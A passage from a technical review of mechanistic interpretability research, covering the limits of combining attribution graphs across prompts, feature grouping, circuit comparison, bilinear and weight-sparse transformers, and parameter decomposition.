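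Even "presence" depends on a threshold. Across 500 edits, 94.4 per cent of the nodes on the edited side counted as new when they only had to have been inactive before the edit. The share fell to 14.0 per cent when a node's change also had to exceed the 99th percentile of node changes on prompts about facts that the edit should not have affected.

### Why an average is not a mechanism

We leave out D and E and assume that C becomes active when its input exceeds 0.8. The three models below have the same mean graph, in which both edges have a strength of 0.5.

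| | First half of the prompts | Second half | Presence of A and of B | If A is switched off, C falls silent on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A gives 1, B gives 0 | A gives 0, B gives 1 | 50% each | half the prompts |
| Model 2 | A gives 0.5, B gives 0.5 | A gives 0.5, B gives 0.5 | 100% each | every prompt |
| Model 3 | A gives 1, B gives 1 | A gives 0, B gives 0 | 50% each | no prompt |

Model 1 has two alternative routes to C. Model 2 needs both inputs at once. In model 3, either input alone would be enough, so each backs up the other. The mean graph resembles model 2 whichever model produced it, so for models 1 and 3 it describes a mechanism that occurs on no prompt. Expected residual attribution, the average researchers use to rank virtual weights, has the same weakness.

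How often each feature appears distinguishes model 2 from the other two models, but not model 1 from model 3. To tell those two apart, a researcher has to record which features occur together, or switch A off and see what happens. Recording pairs takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of features, and some mechanisms depend on three or more features at once.

Another precaution is to sort the prompts before combining their graphs. Franco and colleagues found that single-prompt circuits in the name-completion task fall into families, and that different sentence templates give systematically different circuits. Averaging within a family is safer than averaging over all the prompts, although a family can still contain alternatives like those in model 1.

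### Features that split as the dictionary grows

The examples so far rely on the assumption that the same feature is active whenever the model does the same thing. The Anthropic team that developed attribution graphs tested this assumption on the many features that promote a particular next word. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and every "say during" feature was active on only some of them. The features also seemed to become less general as the CLT grew.

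This is called feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones. Each may well represent something real, such as a kind of context in which "during" comes next. But the intersection of the twelve graphs contains no "say during" feature, even if the model promotes the word in the same way every time. If four features each covered three of the prompts, each would have a presence of 25 per cent, and a dictionary ten times larger might lower that further. Frequencies therefore depend on dictionary size as well as on the model.

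A related problem, feature absorption, occurs when a general feature fails to activate on some of the examples it should cover because more specific features represent them. A dictionary might have a feature for American cities that doesn't activate on New York or Los Angeles because those cities have their own features. A researcher who combined graphs for twenty American cities, including these two, would then find two exceptions that come from the dictionary and may not exist in the model.

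Smaller dictionaries split features less but capture less of the model's computation. Grouping related features by hand, as the Anthropic team did, takes a lot of work and makes generality hard to study, because each prompt activates a different subset of a group. Researchers have since tried to automate the grouping.

### Groups based on behaviour across prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, start with the graph of one prompt, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model then writes four or five similar sentences about the concepts in it, which serve as probes. Fixed rules assign each feature to one of four roles, based on where it is most active across the probes:

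- It detects one particular word.
- It detects a family of related words.
- It responds diffusely to a relation, such as one thing containing another.
- It promotes a word that is about to appear.

One feature in layer 20 shows why several prompts help. On the original prompt it was most active on "is", so it could have been a detector for that word. On the probes it was also active on "the" and "as", and most strongly on a "the" directly before "capital". The rules therefore labelled it as promoting "capital". Features with the same role and the same word form a supernode.

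In Gemma 2 2B, the Dallas graph had 1,182 features, and the method sorted 458 of them into eight supernodes. Birardi and Paulo tested the supernodes by trying to change the model's answer. They suppressed one state's supernodes and amplified the corresponding ones from another state's graph, while letting attention change in response. With Austin as the target, this worked for 40 of the 49 other states. It worked for 38 when the target supernodes came from a human's annotation of the Dallas graph. Random features from the same layers never worked, and the graph's most influential features worked for at most 6 states.

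They then tried all pairs of states, along with three other kinds of question:

| Question | Pairs | Supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a work's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

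These figures favor the supernodes, because a pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, after a search for the best amplification that started at a factor of 20. But the two baselines also had their amplification tuned, and the extra attempts can't explain the whole gap between the baselines and the supernodes, except perhaps for paintings.

The 2,450 pairs are all the ordered pairs of 50 states, so the first row covers its whole domain rather than a sample. But that domain is one sentence template with one city per state, and more than a quarter of the swaps failed. States such as Nevada and Vermont rarely worked as targets. The swaps also test only whether the groups carry a state's identity, not the edges between groups, which a general circuit would have to get right.

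Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group the units of many graphs at once. Their units are the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which belong to the model itself and so can't split when someone trains a larger dictionary. On each prompt, a neuron has two lists of numbers: how much each input token contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. For two neurons, let a be the cosine similarity of the first lists and b that of the second, with negative values set to zero. Their similarity on that prompt is the harmonic mean

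2ab / (a + b)

and the method averages this over all prompts on which both neurons appear in the graph. It then divides the neurons into a number of clusters that the researcher chooses.

The similarity is the harmonic mean of a and b, so a = 0.9 and b = 0.6 give 0.72. If two neurons respond to the same tokens but push the output in opposite directions, b is zero, so the similarity is also zero, however large a is. On questions about state capitals, at most 0.1 per cent of the pairs within a cluster had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with more than 10 per cent for a standard clustering method.

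However, averaging over prompts gives two neurons that never appear on the same prompt a similarity of zero, even if they do the same job on different prompts. This happens to A and B in model 1, and to "say during" features that cover separate sets of prompts. The clustering can still join such units through others that resemble both, but it isn't guaranteed to.

One language model then describes each cluster, and another uses the description to predict the cluster's inputs and outputs. For eight clusters from the capitals task, including "Texas" and "say Austin", the correlation between predicted and actual input contributions averaged 0.77 with automatic descriptions and 0.78 with human ones. For output contributions, it averaged 0.81 and 0.65 respectively. The predictions concerned the same prompts that the describing model had seen, so these scores show that the descriptions summarise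 the sample well, but not that they apply to other questions.

### What recurs over a hundred prompts

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) counted how often individual features recur instead of grouping them. Their graphs explain the score of a linear probe rather than an output token. A linear probe is a direction in the model's activations that separates texts with some property from texts without it. They studied probes for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and whether a question needs several steps of reasoning. For each property, they made graphs for 100 prompts in Gemma 2 2B and identified the features whose presence best predicted the probe's score.

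These top features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The team concludes that the graphs differ at the periphery but share a stable core, and that causal claims about how the model encodes a concept therefore extend beyond individual inputs.

The comparison with random features is weak evidence for that conclusion. A feature that is almost never present can't predict anything, so good predictors will appear in more prompts than random features whatever the mechanism. The individual frequencies are more informative, and they vary widely. Two first-layer features for insults were each present in about half the toxicity prompts. Three of the more useful truthfulness features were each present in only 14 to 21 prompts.

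A feature can also appear in many graphs without being relevant to the task. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of the 100 graphs, but it was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it seems to respond to film reviews in general. Another feature appeared in 71 of the reasoning graphs and in none of the graphs for simple factual questions. It responds to choices such as "formal or casual", so it may reflect how the dataset phrases its questions more than how the model reasons.

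*Circuit-Diff* gives a clearer warning against ranking features by how often they recur. Among 25 edits to different facts, one feature that promotes French word forms ranked near the top for four, all of which concerned France or French. Another ranked near the top for 12 unrelated edits. It was active at the layers and tokens where the editing method writes its changes, so it probably reflects the method rather than any fact. The paper suggests discounting features that recur in this way, whereas a ranking by frequency would favor them.

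If the 100 prompts are a random sample from a dataset, a presence of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Palit and colleagues can therefore make rough claims about how often a feature takes part, but only for texts like those in their datasets. These claims cover single features, not the paths between them.

The result also depends on what the graphs explain. Removing the features that appeared only in the graphs for a toxicity probe lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that appeared only in the graphs for the next token changed that token every time but barely changed the score. The two computations were largely separate, so merging the two kinds of graph would have mixed them.

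### Different circuits for the same computation

If two sets of prompts produce different graphs, the model may handle those prompts differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this inference with a copying task. A model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten distractor words and then the first five again. It should continue with the sixth. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture weighted by frequency. The task is always the same, so any difference between the circuits must come from the words.

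They extracted circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that replaces the value of each connection between attention heads and MLPs with its value from a corrupted prompt, and removes the connection if the output hardly changes. They ran it on five Pythia models using five sets of words, with three fresh samples of each set, which gave 75 circuits. Overlap in the table is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

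| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Share of circuit accuracy kept by the intersection | Gain from one band's own connections, on that band | Same gain, on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% | 0.76 | 0.73 |

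Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. But when the team added the connections selected for only one band to those common to all five conditions, accuracy rose almost as much on the other bands as on that one (last two columns). This contradicts the structural comparison, which would suggest that the models treat rare and common words differently.

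When the researchers repeated the extraction, only about 1 per cent of the band-specific connections appeared in all three samples. Yet circuits that shared as little as a fifth of their connections worked equally well on each other's test data. The researchers also copied activations at the final token from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the copied activations at least 94 per cent of the time.

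The strict intersection did badly in the larger models, but connections shared by at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the gap to the full circuit in every model above 70M. Redundancy could explain this. If either of two connections is enough and the algorithm keeps one at random in each condition, the chance that it keeps the same one in all five is 2 × (½)⁵, or 1 in 16, so the intersection usually contains neither. But one of the two must be kept in at least three conditions, so a majority vote would always include a working connection. With three or more interchangeable connections, a majority vote could fail, so the best threshold depends on how much redundancy a model has.

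Scoring circuits more leniently, as many studies do, would have hidden all this. Those studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even those the algorithm removed. Under that rule, the accuracy of the 1.4B model's intersection rises by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The finding of a single mechanism could also have come from a method that never detects differences. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six models shown to use different components for the two rules, the same procedure found differences in both structure and function. The main results also held in a smaller study of subject–verb agreement.

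Of these studies, this one best supports a claim about a distribution, because the team sampled its inputs at random, repeated the extraction and tested each circuit on the other conditions. It supports the claim that, on random sequences of this form, these models copy rare and common words by the same computation between components. The tests could have missed advantages of up to one or two percentage points. They also didn't examine features within components, which matters because the same heads can exchange different signals, as in Franco and colleagues' multilingual circuits.

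### Statistics over every head

All of these methods start from a chosen task. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) use methods from brain imaging to describe all of a model's attention heads without choosing a task. They measure two kinds of connection between heads. Structural connection is computed from the weights alone, as the sum of the strengths of Q-, K- and V-composition between an earlier head and a later one. Functional connection is the correlation between the sizes of two heads' outputs over a large sample of ordinary text, after correcting for the size of the residual stream that all heads read.

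The team clustered GPT-2 Small's heads by functional connection and compared the clusters with the seven roles that earlier work had assigned to 26 heads in the name-completion circuit. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the clusters scored 0.37 with the correction and 0.41 without it. Shuffling the roles gave about 0.17, and a network with random weights scored 0.05. Heads with similar roles therefore tend to be active together even on text unrelated to the task. This result describes average behaviour on ordinary text, and a correlation can't show whether one head affects another or both respond to the same input.

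The structural connections don't depend on any text, but they describe only what one head could send to another. They were also a poor guide to which heads are active together. Across the whole model, the correlation between structural and functional connection was −0.03 in GPT-2 Small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B. It was higher in some parts, reaching 0.40 in the early layers of Pythia-160M and 0.20 in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 Small. The correlation may be weak partly because of how structural connection is measured. Unlike the composition score of Elhage and colleagues, the measure doesn't divide by the size of the matrices, so a head with large weights appears strongly connected to every other head. It also leaves out the MLPs, through which one head can influence another indirectly.

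## Networks designed so that their weights can be read

All the methods so far start from an ordinary trained model, whose training does nothing to make its weights readable. Some researchers instead change the network, either by removing the non-linear functions that make a weight's effect depend on the input, or by forcing most of the weights or most of the attention to be zero.

### Layers without a threshold

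Many current language models use a gated MLP layer. It multiplies the input x by two matrices, W and V, applies a non-linear function σ to one of the results, multiplies the two results entry by entry (written ⊙), and applies an output matrix P:

output = P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx))

A bilinear layer leaves out the activation function σ. Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that this would make the layer easier to interpret. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues developed ways to read its weights in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

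Each hidden unit a now computes (w_a · x)(v_a · x), where w_a and v_a are rows of W and V. The result contains only products of two inputs. The same is true of the layer's output along any direction, which is a weighted sum of hidden units:

output along a direction = xᵀQx, where Q = Σ_a c_a w_a v_aᵀ

Here c_a is the strength with which unit a writes to that direction. The entry of Q in row i and column j multiplies xᵢxⱼ. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, averaging the two matching entries changes nothing and makes Q symmetric. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors rᵢ of length 1, with eigenvalues λᵢ, so

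xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (rᵢ · x)²

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one hidden unit, with w = (1, 2) and v = (2, 1). Its output is

(x₁ + 2x₂)(2x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁² + 5x₁x₂ + 2x₂²

The symmetric matrix has diagonal entries of 2 and off-diagonal entries of 2.5. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 4.5, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −0.5. The output is therefore 4.5(x₁ + x₂)²/2 − 0.5(x₁ − x₂)²/2.

| Input | First term | Second term | Output |
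|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (−1, −1) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (1, 0) | 2.25 | −0.25 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The first eigenvector alone gives a fair approximation, and the two together are exact for every input. A virtual weight into a ReLU feature is not guaranteed to be exact, because other inputs may keep the feature below its threshold. An input and its negative also have the same effect, because the terms are squared.

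The change reduces performance only slightly. In tests by Pearce and colleagues, language models with bilinear layers matched the loss of models with SwiGLU, a widely used gated layer, after the same training time, but were slightly worse after the same amount of data. According to *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025), bilinear layers lag further behind in some settings. That paper proposes a new activation function intended to close the gap while keeping the weights readable.

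### What the eigenvectors show

Pearce and colleagues began with small image classifiers with a single bilinear layer. For each digit in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they took the digit's unembedding vector as the output direction and displayed the eigenvectors as images. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues respond to evidence against a 5, such as a curve at the top right where the stroke should be. In models trained on clothing images, the eigenvectors pick out edges, including the gap between trouser legs.

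Only a small fraction of a digit's 512 eigenvalues were large enough to matter. In the earlier *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept 10 of 300 eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1 per cent of accuracy. When the researchers retrained a model from a different random start, the leading eigenvectors also reappeared, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, whereas many transcoder features do not reappear after such retraining.

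Pearce and colleagues checked their method on a public interpretability challenge whose answer was already known. The task was to work out how a classifier labels images of digits. The hidden rule was to answer "true" if an image resembles one particular picture of a 1, or that picture with light and dark reversed. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues couldn't analyse the challenge's own network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. One eigenvalue dominated, and its eigenvector was a picture of the target. The eigenvector's contribution to the output depends on the square of its dot product with the image, so the reversed picture counts too.

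The weights also showed signs of overfitting. In models trained without added noise, some eigenvectors had large values at pixels near the border, which are almost always blank. Pearce and colleagues used this to build adversarial patterns without running the model. Because adding an eigenvector for the digit 3 to an image might also activate overlapping eigenvectors for other digits, they calculated a pattern whose dot product is 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the other leading ones. The pattern doesn't look like a 3, but adding it to other images made the model much more likely to answer 3, and accuracy fell much further than with a shuffled version of the pattern. In the model trained without noise, a pattern confined to border pixels that are active in fewer than 1 per cent of images also worked, a weakness that ordinary test images would hardly have revealed.

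The inner layers of a language model have no ready-made output directions like those for digits, so Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of an MLP layer in a six-layer model that writes simple stories. This let them calculate from the weights how strongly each pair of input features drives an output feature. One output feature is active on words such as "not" and promotes words such as "good". Its weights are strongly positive for pairs that combine a negation feature with a feature that promotes words like "bad". Neither kind of feature has much effect alone, so the layer computes something like a logical AND, which reverses the sentiment of the next word.

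An AND has a recognisable pair of eigenvalues. The product of two features is

x₁x₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)²/2 − ½(x₁ − x₂)²/2

and if either feature is zero, the two terms cancel. The negation feature's matrix likewise had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. The two eigenvectors predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 for large activations.

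The researchers chose this example for its clarity, but the low-rank structure was common. In three language models with up to 16 layers, a single eigenvector per feature gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two gave most features a correlation above 0.75. These figures cover only tokens on which the feature was active, so they don't show how often the approximation would wrongly predict activity elsewhere. The fit also improved a great deal when the autoencoders trained for longer, so some of the simplicity must come from the features the autoencoders learned from data rather than from the model's weights.

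### Several layers and attention

The output of one bilinear layer contains products of two inputs. A second layer multiplies these products together, which gives products of four inputs. L layers give a polynomial of degree 2^L, which is 4,096 for 12 layers.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg analysed a two-layer digit classifier by treating each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction of the first. With 300 dimensions, this can produce 300 × 300 = 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors for each digit. In practice, one positive and one negative second-layer eigenvalue usually stood out. For the digit 6, the first-layer eigenvectors behind the positive one showed sharp lines typical of a 6, while some of those behind the negative one showed vague shapes that resemble a 6. They suspect that the vague shapes help the model reject lookalikes. They doubt that the method alone would be useful for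 very large models, since the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. An eigenvector can also have two meanings. For example, one for the digit 1 responds to strokes that slant either way, because squaring removes the difference in sign.

The other parts of the transformer are a further obstacle. Softmax attention and normalisation both involve division, so neither is a polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, replace softmax with the product of two simple scores, each with its own queries and keys:

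Aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)(q′ᵢ · k′ⱼ)

The weight for one position no longer depends on the scores of the others, a dependence that makes ordinary attention hard to read. The layer's output has degree five, four from the scores and one from the values. The researchers report that transformers built this way perform comparably to standard ones on language tasks.

If whole networks are polynomials, they can be compared through their coefficients. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define a similarity that works like the cosine between two vectors. It equals the agreement between two networks' outputs over random Gaussian inputs, and it can be computed layer by layer without writing out the full polynomials. A score of 1 shows, as no set of test prompts could, that the networks compute the same function on every input, up to a positive constant factor.

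The researchers tested the measure on a classifier for photographs of house numbers. They trained in a backdoor so that the model would classify any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The weight-based similarity revealed the change and located it in the output for 9, while comparing the model's outputs on clean images before and after the backdoor training did not reveal it. The measure does not explain how a network works, and scores below 1 depend on the choice of Gaussian noise, which may weight inputs very differently from real images or text.

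The weights of ordinary transformers can't be read this way. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes TensorLens, a method that writes a whole standard transformer, including softmax, as one large array of numbers. But the array changes with the input, so each array describes only what the model did with one text.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI kept the usual non-linear functions and removed connections from the model itself, rather than from a substitute for it as in Drori's sparsely connected CLTs. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. The share of nonzero weights fell gradually during the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

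With so few connections, each neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, called channels. This makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many channels. Individual channels and neurons can then plausibly serve as units of explanation, without training a dictionary of features.

The team wrote 20 simple tasks with two answers each, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on–off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data. An optimiser then adjusted the switches to keep the task loss low using as few nodes as possible. The circuit's edges are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.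 At the same task loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value.
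3. At the end of the string, the query is positive and nearly constant. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark.

The attention pattern is easy to explain here because the query hardly depends on the text. To check this on all kinds of training text, Gao and colleagues replaced the query with a constant. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 nats when they removed the query.

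The work's announcement described such circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". They cover a whole task, but the task still determines which weights the researchers look at. The two neurons and two attention channels in the quotation circuit have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses 9. The team is optimistic that someone could find this circuit without data from the task, but less optimistic about a circuit that decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections, and components that the simplified description omits have another 1,217.

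The bracket circuit nevertheless provided the best evidence that this kind of reading can work. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.15. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so the circuit can tell nested lists from flat ones. But two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so a long nested list looks flat. Gao and colleagues derived this weakness from the circuit and then found it in the full, unpruned model. They also derived a second weakness, which let them make the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment.

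Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Some of this extra computation may be avoidable, but current chips are designed for dense matrices, and the team doubts that sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones. Making a model of a given size sparser also worsens its predictions. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improves its predictions and makes its circuits smaller. So far, the team has struggled to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

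### Small circuits that may be unfaithful

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, weight-sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori also found several signs that the circuits misrepresent the model.

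Drori tested pruning on a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the original task, the model reads a sentence about a named person and continues with "he" or "she". Drori changed the right answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit that was more than 95 per cent accurate, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the original task. It seems that pruning a large network can produce behaviour that the whole network doesn't have.

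Circuits for real tasks had problems too. One head attends strongly to the person's name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned circuit. Uniform attention works there only because the remaining value channels barely activate on anything but names. Some nodes also changed meaning. For example, one was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit.

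The clearest failure came from sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned only on sentences whose two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the pronoun right either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The second rule is always wrong when both names have the same gender, but the full model was right on 81 per cent of those sentences. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required loss, and many of these found a circuit that follows the second rule. An analyst who studied one of these circuits would wrongly predict how the model usually handles ordinary sentences with two names of the same gender.

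Drori suspects that the way nodes are switched off causes part of the problem. Drori set their activations to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas the OpenAI team set them to their averages. Using averages might be more faithful, but then even choosing the right pronoun took about 100 nodes. Normalisation also gives small circuits an unfair advantage, because removing nodes shrinks the residual stream and the final normalisation then magnifies the contributions of the remaining nodes. Fixing the normalisation factors at their original values made the circuits much larger. It improved their behaviour on same-gender sentences in one model and made it worse in another.

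Drori stresses that these results count against the pruning method, not against training with sparse weights. OpenAI's circuits also have some support that Drori's lack. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the full model severely damages the model's performance on the task, and the predictions made from the bracket circuit were correct. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would fail a stricter test, which replaces each discarded node's activation with a value drawn at random from the training data. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggests an adversarial version, in which a faithful circuit should still work when the discarded nodes that do the most harm are restored.

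### Describing a single weight in code

Pruning starts from a task, so it can explain a weight's role in that task but miss its other roles. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) start from a single weight in an MLP layer and try to describe when it matters in ordinary text. They set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. They then show these tokens, with a few tokens of context, to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions that each return true or false for any position in a text.

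To score a function, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where the function is true:

recovery = 1 − (rise in loss with the weight restored there) / (rise in loss without the weight)

They calculate the same quantity with the weight restored only where the function is false, and call it the inverse. A good function has a high recovery and a low inverse. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the function is true leaves a rise of 0.0001, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the function is false leaves a rise of 0.0008, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, which is 0.8 here. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of positions.

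For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from", and this check accounts for essentially all of the weight's effect. Other weights were less clear, and the share of weights that passed depended heavily on how strictly the researchers tested the functions.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the function | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
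|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to nonzero weights. Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Between them, sparsity raised the strictest figure about sixfold. The first column shows how easily a language model can find a plausible pattern for a weight that has no real pattern. Changing the language model used to find patterns shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the four models being compared stayed in the same order.

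Weights with larger effects on the loss passed more often. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the strictest test. The method can also give more detail than a neuron's label. One neuron appears to detect numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights have separate roles, including ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Most of the successful functions look up the current token or its neighbour. They can't express a condition such as "this refers to a person", so the figures may be too low. But as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out, a function shows when a weight matters, not what it does. In a public viewer for OpenAI's model, Lin and colleagues also show a neuron that is most positive on Python's keyword "for" and most negative on its function "sorted", so both signs need an explanation.

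### Further training for sparse attention

It is much cheaper to begin with an existing model. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues added a gate to every attention connection and trained the model a little further. The gate between query i and key j is open with probability

σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A closed gate multiplies the attention weight by zero. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while it keeps the loss below a chosen limit.

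| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Connections still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters) | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

The loss rose slightly in both models, so the abstract's phrase "without sacrificing performance" is not quite exact. OLMo did about as well as before on a range of standard tests. For texts of 512 tokens, an average head in OLMo has one or two connections per token.

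The circuits also became smaller. In a copying task, 61 attention heads accounted for 90 per cent of GPT-2's preference for the right answer in the original model, compared with 9 in the sparse one. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention connections.

Attribution graphs benefited too. Draye and colleagues trained CLTs on both versions of GPT-2 and identified which heads carry each edge. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the modified model carried 80 per cent of the influence from the features for "large" to the output "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Identifying the heads behind a graph's edges took minutes instead of hours, because a head with a closed gate contributes exactly zero.

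These explanations still cover only single prompts or single tasks. The model's weight matrices remain dense, and the text determines which gates open. The formula also applies the gates after softmax, so a position behind a closed gate passes on no information, but its score still reduces the attention that other positions receive. An analyst who looks only at the open connections could miss what determines their strength.

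### From the readable network to the ordinary one

If people used bilinear or weight-sparse models in practice, it would be enough to understand those models. People could conceivably use bilinear MLPs, since they lose so little performance. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg also found that further training on a small amount of data could turn TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, into a bilinear one with about the loss they would expect from full training. Weight-sparse models require far too much compute for practical use, so their main use would be to explain dense models.

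Similar behaviour is weak evidence that two models work the same way. Gao and colleagues compared the losses of a sparse and a dense model token by token and found a correlation of 0.93, almost the same as the 0.94 between two dense models trained from different random starts. The same tokens are evidently difficult for both models, but the models could still predict them by different steps.

A readable model that starts from an ordinary model's weights is more closely connected to that model, but further training can change how it performs a task. GPT-2's copying circuit shrinks from 61 heads to 9 after such training, and the smaller size doesn't show why. The other 52 heads may have been redundant all along, which is how Draye and colleagues interpret such results, or training may have moved their function into the remaining nine.

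Gao and colleagues tried to link a sparse model to a particular dense model. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate the activations of one model into those of the other before every attention and MLP layer. A computation can then begin in one model and finish in the other, and training pushes the result to match the dense model's prediction.

In a four-layer sparse model, the team found a channel that represents the type of quotation mark. They changed it from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single mark. A second channel indicates whether a line of code begins with a word such as "while" and so should end in a colon. Changing this channel and translating the change into the dense model also had the intended effect, but a weaker one.

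The two models therefore seem to share some information at the same depth. As with transcoders, that doesn't establish that they compute it the same way between bridges. A harder test would be to use a sparse circuit to predict a previously unknown failure of the dense model, as the team did for the sparse model's failure on long lists.

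## Splitting the parameters themselves into components

Even with bridges, a readable network may compute things differently from the ordinary one it is meant to explain. Unlike a transcoder, which has weights of its own, parameter decomposition splits the ordinary network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights. Running all the pieces together is the same as running the model, and running only some of them is the same as running it with part of its weights removed.

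Each piece is called a parameter component. Researchers want each component to be simple and the network to need only a few of them on any one input. Without those two conditions, the whole network could count as a single component, and the sum would still equal the original parameters.

### Why the weights don't determine the split

Suppose a layer doubles two numbers, so that its output is (2x₁, 2x₂). Here are two ways to split it:

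(2x₁, 0) + (0, 2x₂)

(x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁)

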